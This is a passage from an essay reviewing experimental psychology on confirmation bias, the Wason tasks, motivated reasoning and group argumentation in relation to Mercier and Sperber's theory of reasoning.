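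The same distinction matters for the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and tells the participant that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The participant proposes other sets, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. Many people guess that the rule is "three even numbers in ascending order", try sets such as 8, 10, 12, hear "yes" every time and announce their guess. Wason's rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Hearing "yes" to 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

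Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it usually makes sense to test cases where one expects a "yes", which they called a positive test strategy. If Wason's rule had been "numbers that go up by two", someone who guessed "ascending even numbers" could have tried 4, 10, 20, heard "no" and learned that the guess was wrong. Positive tests cannot expose a mistake if every set that fits the guess also fits the real rule, and Wason designed the task that way. Mercier and Sperber therefore see the strategy as a sensible habit that fails on this task.

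But fewer than one participant in ten falsified their own guess, even when the experimenter told them to try. Mercier and Sperber attribute this to the lack of anyone arguing with the participants, which meant they never started to reason. That explanation could cover almost any failure by a person working alone. There is better evidence from versions of the task in which the guess seems to come from someone else, where more people try to falsify it and they give it up more readily.

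### Four cards

Wason's selection task, from 1966, has become the standard example of bad reasoning about a simple rule. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant sees E, K, 4 and 7, and has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

- **E** is a vowel. An odd number on the back would break the rule, so the participant has to turn it over.
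- **K** is a consonant, and the rule covers only vowels. Nothing on the back could break it.
- **4** is even. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.
- **7** is odd. A vowel on the back would break the rule, so the participant has to turn it over.

The right answer is E and 7. Only about 10 per cent of people find it on their own, though groups do far better. In experiments that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported in 1970, 46 per cent chose E and 4, and 33 per cent chose only E.

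People pick the cards that the rule mentions, whether or not those cards could confirm it. This explains why they choose the 4, which can fit the rule but never break it, without assuming that they are looking for confirmation. Jonathan Evans and a colleague showed this in 1973 by changing the rule to "if there is a vowel on one side, there is *not* an even number on the other". People still chose E and 4, which were now the right cards, because a vowel with an even number would break the new rule. Mercier and Sperber place the bias one step later, when people look for ways to justify the choice they have already made.

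Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, asked people to test rules, some of which they would rather not believe. In one study, the rule implied that the participant would die early. In another, it was a stereotype of the form "all members of group A are Y". More than half of the group's members solved the task when the stereotype was negative. Fewer than 20 per cent of people did when they were outside the group or the stereotype was flattering.

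Group members who read an unflattering stereotype seem to have done better because they wanted it to be false, not just because they know people who don't fit it. Those who read a flattering stereotype must know such people too, and they did no better than outsiders. In *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015), researchers used a similar task around the 2012 US presidential election, with claims such as "The incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops". How people tested these claims depended partly on their ideology and on which candidate the claim favoured.

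Some researchers dispute that deliberation mostly defends first impressions. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled hundreds of experiments, and Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, announced a later version of the analysis that covers 228. In their theory, intuition leads people to the cards that match the rule, and deliberation leads them to possible counterexamples. On this view, people can correct their own mistakes by deliberating, without an opponent. This may well describe the tenth or so who succeed alone. But since so few succeed, either most people don't deliberate or deliberation doesn't usually lead them to the counterexample.

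### Unwelcome conclusions and limited memory

People show a similar pattern with syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises to a conclusion. Fewer than 10 per cent of people solve "No C are B; all B are A; therefore some A are not C", though it is easy enough when C, B and A are cats, beagles and animals. People tend to settle on the first conclusion that occurs to them. When that conclusion is absurd, such as "all fish are trout", they try to show that the premises lead to the opposite, and they get more problems right. Psychologists use the term belief bias for this tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions too easily and look harder at the rest.

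A lack of working memory is a common explanation for mistakes of this kind, but people seem to have enough of it to look for counterexamples when they want to find them. The search is hard because a person has to keep the premises in mind while imagining a situation in which the conclusion is false. An absurd conclusion doesn't make this any easier, and people spend no longer on problems that have one.

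Differences between people also count against the memory explanation. Stanovich and his colleagues (2013) report that, across many kinds of experiment, myside bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one experiment, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with greater cognitive ability were no less one-sided. Success in the selection task, however, correlates moderately with general intelligence, at 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Mental capacity therefore helps people solve an abstract puzzle but does little to stop them favouring their own side.

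### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

If people are lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they hear them, they should reject some of their own arguments when they think someone else made them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this with a trick. They gave 237 people in the United States five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain it. They then showed them the problems again, with their earlier answers and what they described as another participant's answer and argument, and let them change their minds.

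On the fourth problem, the researchers attributed to each participant an answer they had not given, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as another person's. When the researchers later described the trick, 53 per cent said they had noticed it, although only about a third of those could say which problem it was. Of the 47 per cent who did not report noticing, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. This group rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of the arguments for right ones.

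Participants might have improved simply because they saw the problem twice. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 174 people, who gave a quick, intuitive answer, then saw the problem again and had to justify the answer or change it. Few changed it, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13 per cent) as a wrong one (17 per cent), so writing a justification did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Later they were shown their own justifications as if a stranger had written them. Those who did not notice rejected 69 per cent of the bad ones and 43 per cent of the good ones.

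People who had answered correctly were more likely to spot the trick, so excluding those who spotted it removed many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention. That could explain why they didn't recognise their own words, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

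Listeners judged arguments only moderately well. They correctly accepted good arguments or rejected bad ones 63 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 64 per cent in the second. This was better than chance and better than they had done as authors, but they still rejected about two in five good arguments.

In *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?*, Uwe Peters (2020) describes an experiment in which Lars Hall and colleagues gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles and then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements. In 69 per cent of cases, people missed at least one reversal, and they tended to defend positions opposite to the ones they had just taken. So it seems that people can find reasons for a view they didn't reach by reasoning.

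### Wanting a conclusion to be true

A person can favour a belief because they already hold it or because they want it to be true. Motivated reasoning is a search for reasons guided by what a person wants to be true. Kunda (1990) counts as a motive any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning. Myside bias doesn't require such a motive. Peters gives the example of someone who thinks climate catastrophe is unavoidable, hates the thought, and still collects evidence for the belief.

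In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez began a series of experiments in which people received a fake medical result. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper. The researchers told some that a colour change would indicate an unhealthy enzyme deficiency, and told others that no change would indicate it. In one version, they also told participants how often the test gave false alarms. When that rate was high, participants with bad news used it to question the test, while those with a reason to accept the result gave it little weight. In another version, participants listed events in their medical history that might have affected the test. Those with bad news listed more, and the more events people listed, the less they trusted the test.

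Mercier and Sperber point out that this isn't plain wishful thinking, because the participants looked for reasons to doubt the result instead of simply ignoring it. People who expected to have to defend the claim that they were healthy would do the same. However, it is hard to see whom the participants expected to argue with. People might also look for such reasons just to feel less worried, and these experiments don't show which explanation is right.

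Corey Guenther and Mark Alicke found a similar asymmetry in 2008. They gave people a simple perceptual task, told them it measured "mental acuity", and gave them good or bad scores. A few minutes later, they revealed that the scores were fake. People with good scores still thought they had done well, while people with bad scores accepted the correction completely. If people just found it hard to drop a first impression, both groups would have held on to theirs.

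In a 1980 experiment, Asher Koriat and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Some participants wrote down reasons for their answer, some wrote down reasons against it, and a control group wrote nothing. Those who wrote supporting reasons were just as overconfident as the control group, meaning surer of their answers than their accuracy justified, probably because most people think of supporting reasons anyway. Those who wrote opposing reasons were much less overconfident. Later researchers have replicated this and extended it to other errors, including hindsight bias, in which people overestimate how predictable an outcome was. People can therefore think of reasons against their own answers, but mostly don't unless asked.

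The best evidence that an audience matters comes from research on bolstering. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion shift further toward it when they think about it, and more so if they expect to have to justify it. We would expect this if people were preparing a defence, but not if the cause were limited memory or a private wish to feel better.

### Do listeners judge fairly?

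Charles Lord and colleagues published the best-known evidence that listeners don't judge arguments fairly in 1979. They recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty and gave them two studies of whether it deters crime, with almost identical methods, one seeming to show that it does and the other that it doesn't. Each side judged the study that contradicted its opinion to be much worse conducted, and people's opinions became more extreme, an effect known as attitude polarisation. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge got a similar result in 2006 with equally strong arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and the participants who knew most about politics polarised most.

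Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion and used the task to produce arguments for it, so they were not really evaluating. Other experiments support part of this reply. People often spend longer on an argument when they disagree with its conclusion, and they spend most of the extra time finding objections. But if every biased judgement counts as production, the claim that listeners are fair is almost impossible to refute, especially since real listeners nearly always have opinions already.

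Mercier draws a better distinction, between judging an argument and accepting its conclusion. Sarah can accept that a flat in Brooklyn would shorten Martin's commute and still prefer the one in Soho, because that one fair point doesn't outweigh everything else she has considered. Rejecting a conclusion therefore doesn't show that someone has misjudged the argument. This can't explain away the death penalty study, though, because its participants were rating how well pieces of research were done, which they should have judged fairly.

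The two studies were almost equally good, so the experiment could show that people hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard, but not whether they can tell good evidence from bad. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested that in 1979 by presenting students with strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who would have had to take it were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Listeners in Trouche and colleagues' experiments also preferred good arguments to bad ones, though they rejected a lot of both. Arguing can be worthwhile as long as listeners accept good arguments more often than bad ones, even if they are harder to convince when they dislike the conclusion.

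Part of what looks like bias may also be Bayesian updating, revising a belief according to how likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. The title of Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* presents the bias as this process going wrong. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime and thinks any study has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Suppose also that sound studies get the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 50 per cent of the time.

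- A sound study would find deterrence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an unsound one with probability 0.5. If a study finds deterrence, the chance that it is sound is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent.
- A sound study would find no deterrence with probability 0.18, and an unsound one again with probability 0.5. If a study finds no deterrence, the chance that it is sound is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26 per cent.

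This reader would rate the unwelcome study much lower even with no wish to protect an opinion. But the two studies cancel out, so the reader should end up exactly as sure as before. This simple kind of Bayesian updating can therefore explain the low ratings but not the polarisation. It might also explain some of the saliva results, since most people are healthy and a surprising test result deserves more suspicion. It does not fit the fake acuity scores, where the same correction should have cancelled good and bad scores equally. Nor does it explain why Koriat's participants became less confident after listing reasons they could have thought of anyway.

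### The bias outside arguments

Mercier and Sperber accept that their case would be weaker if myside bias were found throughout human thinking. In *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, Matthias Michel and Megan Peters (2020) argue that it does occur outside reasoning. Mercier and Sperber can reply that a person who trusts a memory or an expectation is not biased, but this reply is weaker if people also discount evidence that should change their minds.

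Confirmation bias may also benefit individuals even when they don't talk to anyone. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, mention a 2022 model by Germain Lefebvre and colleagues in which the bias helps individuals choose good options when their decisions are noisy.

In Uwe Peters's more elaborate proposal, the bias evolved because confident beliefs about people can be self-fulfilling. For example, a teacher who overrates a pupil may set harder work and show high expectations, which lead the pupil to try harder and improve. The teacher's belief went beyond the evidence at first, and revising it at the first poor result would have reduced its effect. Several studies found such effects only when people were certain of their beliefs. Peters also argues that the bias should apply to beliefs that people don't particularly like, because a group whose members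 all reinforce the same expectations is more predictable.

Peters's proposal, that the bias helps people make their beliefs come true, could partly explain why it persists. But people also show myside bias about logic problems, where believing a wrong answer can't make it right. Peters answers that a trait that evolved for one use can also appear in other situations, as people's fondness for babies' faces makes them warm to adults with similar features. That is possible, but it means that finding the bias in beliefs that can't make themselves true would never count against his proposal. The proposal also doesn't explain why people are so much worse at judging their own arguments than other people's, a difference that Mercier and Sperber predicted. Peters presents his proposal as an addition to other explanations, and that is the best way to take it.

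### What does the speaker gain?

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes doubts that myside bias is an adaptation at all, and in *The enduring enigma of reason* (2018) she disputes Mercier and Sperber's claim that it is the best design for its purpose. Her reasons, according to Peters, are that people with the bias are worse at anticipating what others think, which matters a great deal to a species that depends on cooperation, and that people who offer feeble arguments risk "looking daft" and losing potential partners. Sterelny adds that many objections are easy to foresee, and that someone who has foreseen one has more time to prepare an answer.

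Mercier and Sperber answer that waiting for an objection takes less effort than anticipating it. This makes sense for Martin and Sarah, who can go on discussing flats all evening, but less sense for someone who has one chance to address a hostile meeting.

These objections are mainly about laziness, though. Someone who works out the other side's best point in advance and prepares a reply is still arguing for their own side. Mercier and Sperber could therefore accept that foresight often helps, but they would then have more trouble explaining why people use it so little. When Deanna Kuhn and others asked people to think for a few minutes about questions such as what causes school failure and then defend their views, most had not considered counterarguments. Yet people can find them. When Kuhn and colleagues gave mock jurors a different verdict from their own, nearly all could argue against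 it.

Dogramaci asks how speakers benefit from getting other people to share their beliefs. Speakers would often benefit from making people believe whatever is useful to the speaker, but that is manipulation, and myside bias isn't well suited to it because the bias favours what the speaker already believes. If two people have the same evidence about tomorrow's weather, neither gains anything by converting the other. If one has better evidence and knows it, they can share that evidence. Mercier suggested to him that everyone might do best by assuming their own beliefs are true and letting listeners sort out which ones are. Dogramaci isn't convinced, since people who give way more easily when they disagree might find the truth just as efficiently.

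Reasoning may favour one's own side partly because people often have to act together. If two people with the same evidence disagree about where to find water and will only travel together, each has a reason to persuade the other, because each thinks the other's route won't lead to water. Dogramaci's argument works best for beliefs that don't affect a shared decision. His description of the bias is also too narrow for some of the evidence. The people who rejected a stereotype or questioned a saliva test were defending something they wanted to be true, which is closer to what a self-interested speaker would need.

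He also has a doubt about Ella and Dick. Dividing the work saves a lot of effort if arguments are hard to find, as they may be in bridge design, but in most everyday decisions they aren't. When people do miss an obvious consideration, myside bias is often the reason. Saving effort therefore seems a weak explanation for a bias that appears almost everywhere.

Even if dividing the work helps a group, that doesn't explain how the bias evolved. Peters notes that a trait that helps groups but harms the individuals who have it tends to disappear, because people without it leave more descendants within each group. He also suggests that members of small ancestral groups may have agreed about most things, in which case one-sided arguments would have pushed them further in the same direction.

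### Stubborn groups

Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor used computer simulations to test whether confirmation bias can help a group learn. Simulated people choose between two options that work like slot machines. Option A pays out 49.9 per cent of the time and option B pays out 50 per cent of the time. Each person starts with a weak, random opinion about both. In each round, everyone tries their preferred option 1,000 times, shares the results with their neighbours in a network, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Without confirmation bias, early bad luck can convince everybody that B is worse, so they stop trying it and never find out that they were wrong.

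The researchers added bias by letting people reject their neighbours' results, but never their own. A person accepts a neighbour's result with probability λ^t, where λ is how likely the result seemed in advance and t is the strength of the bias. If a result seemed 5 per cent likely, a person accepts it 5 per cent of the time when t is 1, about 22 per cent when t is 0.5, and always when t is 0.

Groups with this moderate bias settled on the better option more often than groups without it, across different networks and group sizes. Stubborn people kept trying an option that others had abandoned, so the group had more time to discover that it was good. Gabriel and O'Connor found that the benefit was small when the problem was easy, and that groups with the bias took longer to agree, sometimes much longer. When they made people ignore every result below a fixed level of likelihood, groups often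 split into permanent camps, and with a strong enough bias, fewer people ended up with the right belief.

The simulated people exchange data rather than arguments, so the model is far from a conversation. They are also biased as listeners, because they reject other people's results, whereas Mercier and Sperber describe one-sided speakers and fair listeners. That description is closer to the model's unbiased version, in which everyone tests only their own favourite and accepts everything their neighbours report. When the problem was hard, the unbiased groups got the answer wrong more often than the groups whose members listened less fairly.

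## Do people reason better when they argue with others?

People who argue exchange reasons, unlike the simulated people in Gabriel and O'Connor's model, and this makes a large difference on Wason's four-card selection task. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to some people individually and to others in small groups. About a tenth of the individuals solved it, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of the groups. Mercier and Sperber rely heavily on this result because it fits their prediction about discussions between people who disagree.

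In many experiments on this question, people work on a problem alone, discuss it in a group of four or five, and then work on it alone again. A control group works alone throughout. The second solo attempt helps to show whether people understood the answer or just went along with the others.

### Truth wins

When a group discusses a problem with an answer that people can prove, the whole group usually adopts the right answer once one member understands the problem, even if everyone else disagreed at first. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins".

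If a group solved a problem exactly when at least one member could solve it alone, its chance of success would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each person's chance of solving it alone and n is the number of members. With p = 0.1 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Moshman and Geil's groups did far better than that, so some of them probably found the answer even though no member could have found it alone.

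Psychologists call this an assembly bonus, meaning that a group does better than its best member. Mercier and Sperber explain it by saying that people are often wrong in different ways. Suppose one person picks E and 4, and another picks E, 4 and 7. Both are wrong, but if a third person convinces them that nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, the second person is left with E and 7, which is right. They think that people bring the same wrong answers to a group that they would give alone, and that the group succeeds mainly by rejecting them.

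### Later and larger studies

In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), which also used the selection task, 9 per cent of individuals and 50 per cent of groups succeeded. The largest collection of such discussions is *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), which contains 500 online text chats among groups of two to five people. Eleven per cent of people solved the task before the discussion and 33 per cent afterwards. According to *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), by the same team, 64 per cent of the groups did better after talking than before.

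Discussion tripled the success rate, but 33 per cent is still far below what Moshman and Geil found. With 11 per cent succeeding alone, "truth wins" would predict about 30 per cent for groups of three and 37 per cent for groups of four. On average, then, the groups did about as well as if people with the right answer had always persuaded the others and nobody had discovered anything new. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), a later analysis of the same chats, nevertheless concludes that discussion did more than spread the best answer. Both findings could be true if some people with the right answer failed to persuade their group, while other groups found it even though no member had it at the start.

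The chat format may explain part of the gap. Each person submitted their own answer after the discussion, so nobody had to keep arguing until everyone agreed. Later studies have largely confirmed that discussion helps, but 80 per cent now looks like the top of the range.

### Do people just follow the most confident member?

Mercier and Sperber discuss a simpler explanation that Mike Oaksford and colleagues raised in 1999. The person with the right answer might point it out, and the others might accept it because they think that person is the cleverest. Mercier and Sperber reply that, in transcripts of the discussions, most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. Other research suggests that group members decide who is clever by listening to one another's arguments.

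Confidence is harder to rule out, because people with the right answer are often more confident. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident person was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident person was wrong.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence. They first gave 42 students in Paris three problems, including the bat and ball. After each answer, they showed the student a printed argument that someone else had given, without indicating how sure that person was. Students with the wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they saw an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer saw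 an argument for the wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to know, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and nearly all of them could then explain it. None of the 19 people who were right at first changed their minds.

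People who were very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to change their minds as those who were less sure. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one person in 26. So people were responding to the logic of the argument and not just to how it sounded.

In the third experiment, students in Switzerland solved the same puzzle alone and then in groups. The success rate rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Eleven groups had at least one member who had already found the answer, and all eleven adopted it. In four of these groups, the most confident member had got it wrong. Three more groups found the answer although all their members had started out wrong. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the students solved two new puzzles of the same kind on their own. One of these had the opposite answer, so they couldn't solve both by repeating what the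 group had said.

The fourth experiment tested 151 French ten-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. For two of them, there were 12 cases in which the child with the right answer wasn't the most confident in the group, and the group adopted the right answer in 11. For the third problem, about a stamp collector who buys and sells the same stamp several times, the group adopted the right answer in only four of seven such cases. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who understood this problem may have found it hard to contradict a confident friend.

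These experiments show that people can judge an argument on its merits, but not that they usually do. The researchers chose problems on which arguments should matter most, and they excluded people who had the right answer without a good reason for it. Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence can determine a pair's answer even in mathematics.

Some evidence also suggests that people in groups don't simply copy each other's answers. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a problem whose right answer seems wrong at first. The right answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

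### Effort, information and a shared goal

Oaksford and colleagues' other explanation was that people try harder in groups. Mercier and Sperber reply that groups usually achieve less than you would expect from their members' abilities, and that paying people, even quite a lot, mostly doesn't improve their reasoning. People who are paid to solve the selection task may think about it for longer, but they make the same mistakes. This makes a general increase in effort an unlikely explanation. Having someone disagree with them could still motivate people in a particular way, but Mercier and Sperber expect that.

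The philosopher Drew Khlentzos and the psychologist Bruce Stevenson offer a different explanation in *True to the power of one?* (2011), a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's paper. They argue that groups do well because members hear more possible answers, with reasons for them, and because everyone wants to find the right one.

Having more information must be part of the explanation, since an argument is a kind of information. But the results from Claidière and colleagues' groups suggest that hearing other answers without the reasons helps little, at least when the right answer seems wrong at first. In the Paris experiment, students who were right also saw another answer with an argument for it, but the extra information didn't mislead them.

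Mercier and Sperber answer the point about a shared goal by noting that people who work alone also want the right answer, and usually fail. Maciejovsky and Budescu tested the role of a shared goal more directly by replacing discussion with competitive auctions, in which the participants had conflicting interests. People learned to solve the selection task as well as they did in ordinary groups, and could apply what they had learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to the pooling of information and to feedback from the payoffs. So a cooperative goal isn't necessary for the improvement, but discussion doesn't seem to be either, which is a problem for the view that only arguing can produce it. Feedback from payoffs may have partly replaced the objections people raise in a conversation.

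### Problems without a provable answer

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that studies of group tasks outside logic and mathematics have very mixed results. When nobody can prove an answer, they expect good arguments to persuade the group, but the answer it accepts may still be wrong. Mercier's review gives examples in which discussion improved forecasts of political and economic events, medical diagnoses, judicial decisions and the detection of lies. The gains in these examples were at most about 30 per cent, whereas discussion could triple the success rate on problems with a provable answer.

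Discussion can also lead people to worse answers. In 1993 Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave schoolchildren a physics problem that many of them misunderstood, and the children did worse in groups than they had alone. John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky think this was because the children who were wrong were more confident. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer may have had better arguments behind it, because the children hadn't yet learned the difference between ordinary and angular speed. Mercier and Sperber similarly argue that the geologists who rejected continental drift in the early twentieth century reasoned well from what people knew at the time.

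This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Its defenders can credit good arguments when a group gets the right answer, and suggest that the wrong answer had better arguments when it doesn't. To avoid this, researchers would have to rate the arguments before the discussion. Studies of public deliberation on policy come closer to doing so. Mercier reports that better arguments generally changed more opinions in these studies, although repetition sometimes seemed to matter more than quality.

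Moshman has become cautious, concluding in a later review that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size and circumstances.

### Groups that already agree

When people who share an opinion discuss it, they often end up holding a more extreme version of it. This is called group polarisation. Mercier and Sperber argue that it happens because each member thinks of arguments for the shared view, the others hear some that are new to them, and nobody has any reason to look for flaws. When members disagree at the start, discussion often brings them closer together.

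The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described polarisation as a law of group behaviour. Mercier and Sperber think it is mostly a product of artificial situations, because people who agree normally debate only when an experimenter or an institution such as a jury makes them. That seems too quick, since friends who share political views often talk about politics, and may enjoy it because they agree. Mercier and Sperber are more persuasive when they accept the psychologist David Pietraszewski's suggestion that people sometimes argue to show whose side they are on. This would explain why people seek out conversations with those who already agree with them, but it also means that much everyday arguing isn't meant to change anybody's mind.

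According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps when a group has common incentives but disagrees about something. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) propose a way to apply this, though they did not test it. People would come up with their own ideas before a meeting, then use a language model to express them more clearly, and then have it raise objections. The aim is for people to bring different views to the group and be ready to defend them.

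### Are untrained people bad at arguing?

Several commentators on the 2011 paper think that people are poor at producing and judging arguments, in which case reasoning is unlikely to have evolved for that purpose. The philosopher Maralee Harrell, in *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, distinguishes an argument's content, which is what its premises and conclusion claim, from its structure, which is how the premises support the conclusion. In her research, college students without training could usually find the conclusion of a simple argument, but were poor at identifying the premises and explaining how they supported it. She adds that students often lack these skills even in a college course, where the stakes are high, but improve when they are taught.

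Mercier and Sperber reply that these are skills of talking *about* arguments. They compare them to grammar, since a person can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. This is a fair answer to the studies in which people have to label premises or draw diagrams, but a weaker one to the psychologist Christopher Wolfe, who points to failures at judging arguments. In research by Anne Britt and her colleagues, 37 per cent of college students failed to reject arguments that had no support. Wolfe and his colleagues also found that people agreed more with a claim when it came with an absurd reason than with no reason. For example, one absurd reason for Paul to walk to the store was that walking is the best exercise that will ever exist.

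Mercier and Sperber answer that people judge arguments carefully only when they care about the conclusion, and that in a similar experiment from 1978 the effect of bad reasons mostly disappeared when more was at stake. Few people care whether Paul walks to the store, but many everyday claims matter about as little to them. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people judge arguments carefully in only a fairly small part of life.

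Wolfe also found that essays persuade readers better when they mention and rebut the other side's points than when they are one-sided. If people argue one-sidedly in order to persuade, doing so should not make them less persuasive, though an essay has no opponent to raise the objections it leaves out.

Kuhn's objection is about how much people can improve. In *What people may do versus can do* (2011), she describes a programme in which middle-school pupils debated serious issues by computer for several months. At first they mostly set out their own views and paid little attention to their opponents. Later they learned to find weaknesses in the other side's case and to answer rebuttals. Their individual essays on new topics were also better than those of similar pupils at the same school, and more often discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides.

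Mercier and Sperber claim that people argue much better than they reason alone, but they don't deny that teaching helps. Kuhn's results fit that claim, since her pupils learned through debate, but they also show that people can carry the benefits of debate into their private thinking. Poor solitary reasoning is therefore partly due to a lack of practice.

### Children and other cultures

Some ability to judge arguments appears early. In one experiment that Mercier describes, three-year-olds deciding which way a dog had gone tended to believe someone who said they had seen it go that way over someone who just repeated their claim. But children up to the age of eight had trouble telling strong arguments for dividing things unequally from weak ones. Group discussion improves performance on suitable problems even among five-year-olds.

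Arguing with others also improved reasoning among French and Japanese students and among adults in a traditional Maya community. This matters because a trait that evolved in all humans should not depend on Western schooling. But three populations are a small sample, and researchers know much less about how people in these places argue outside the laboratory.

Most people don't expect discussion to help as much as it does. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked people in the United States, India and Japan, as well as European managers and psychologists of reasoning, to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the selection task. All of them underestimated how much better groups do, even when they had just solved the task in a group themselves.

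### What group success reveals about function

Someone who holds the planner view can accept nearly all of this, because a person who wants to plan well gains from listening to others who have noticed something they missed. Mercier and Sperber themselves accept that skill at arguing fits other accounts of what reasoning is for.

We would also expect groups to do better than individuals whatever reasoning evolved for, because it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. Most people can confirm that the ball costs five cents once someone suggests it, and five people are more likely than one to think of it. Groups would have this advantage even if nobody favoured their own side.

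Ease of checking can't explain why people in the experiments on selective laziness rejected their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. The arguments were no easier to check than before, and only their apparent author had changed. This result supports Mercier and Sperber more clearly than the success of groups does, although it comes from fewer experiments.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran argue in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin* that the theory has trouble explaining why groups reason well. If reasoning is for persuading others, discussion should make people quicker at defending what they already believe, not more willing to give it up. Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning evolved for evaluating arguments as well as producing them.

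That answers the objection, but the experiments show only that listeners gain. Listeners come in with a wrong answer and leave with a right one that they can often use again. The evolutionary argument requires speakers to benefit too, and the experiments don't show what someone who already had the right answer gains by persuading the others. In a laboratory, speakers usually get nothing for winning except the chance to finish the task.

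## Does reasoning alone help people choose well for themselves?

A person choosing a flat or a job often has nobody to argue with and no provable answer. On the planner view, explicit reasoning should help in such cases. Mercier and Sperber instead expect it to lead to reason-based choice, where people pick the option that is easiest to justify, whenever they have no strong preference, because they know they may have to defend their decision.

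### Where the two views disagree

The two views often predict the same decision. Mercier and Sperber accept that "in most cases, reasoning is likely to drive us toward good decisions". They suggest this is mostly because better decisions tend to be easier to justify. For example, someone choosing between two identical flights can easily justify booking the cheaper one, which is also the better choice. People also learn many of their reasons from others, and those reasons usually support good decisions. Mercier and Sperber add that psychologists can publish demonstrations of error more easily than demonstrations of success, so the literature may make reasoning look worse than it is.

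This concedes much of the claim that reasoning usually serves the individual. Good decisions are consistent with both views, so the informative cases are those in which one option is easier to justify and another is better for the person. Thinking about such a choice should move people towards the better option if they reason to plan, and towards the more justifiable one if they reason to prepare a defence. Mercier and Sperber accept that such cases may be rare.

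To use these cases, researchers need a way to tell which option is better for the person. They have used what people expect to enjoy, how satisfied they are weeks later, what experts think and how much money people end up with, but some of these standards are better than others.

### A chocolate cockroach

In a 1999 experiment, the decision researcher Christopher Hsee asked people about two chocolates. One weighed two ounces, was worth two dollars and was shaped like a cockroach. The other weighed half an ounce, was worth 50 cents and was shaped like a heart. Sixty-eight per cent chose the cockroach, though 54 per cent expected to enjoy the heart more. If both figures describe the same sort of people, at least 22 per cent would pick a chocolate they expected to enjoy less. Mercier and Sperber argue that people chose the cockroach because its size and price are easy to give as reasons, whereas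 disgust at a harmless piece of chocolate seems irrational and is hard to defend.

The chocolate experiment is a good case because we can judge people's choices by their own predictions of what they would enjoy. But people sometimes predict their feelings badly, and someone who expects to enjoy the heart-shaped chocolate more might still reasonably choose one four times as large. Because it is a single experiment about a snack, it is better as an illustration of reason-based choice than as evidence of how common it is.

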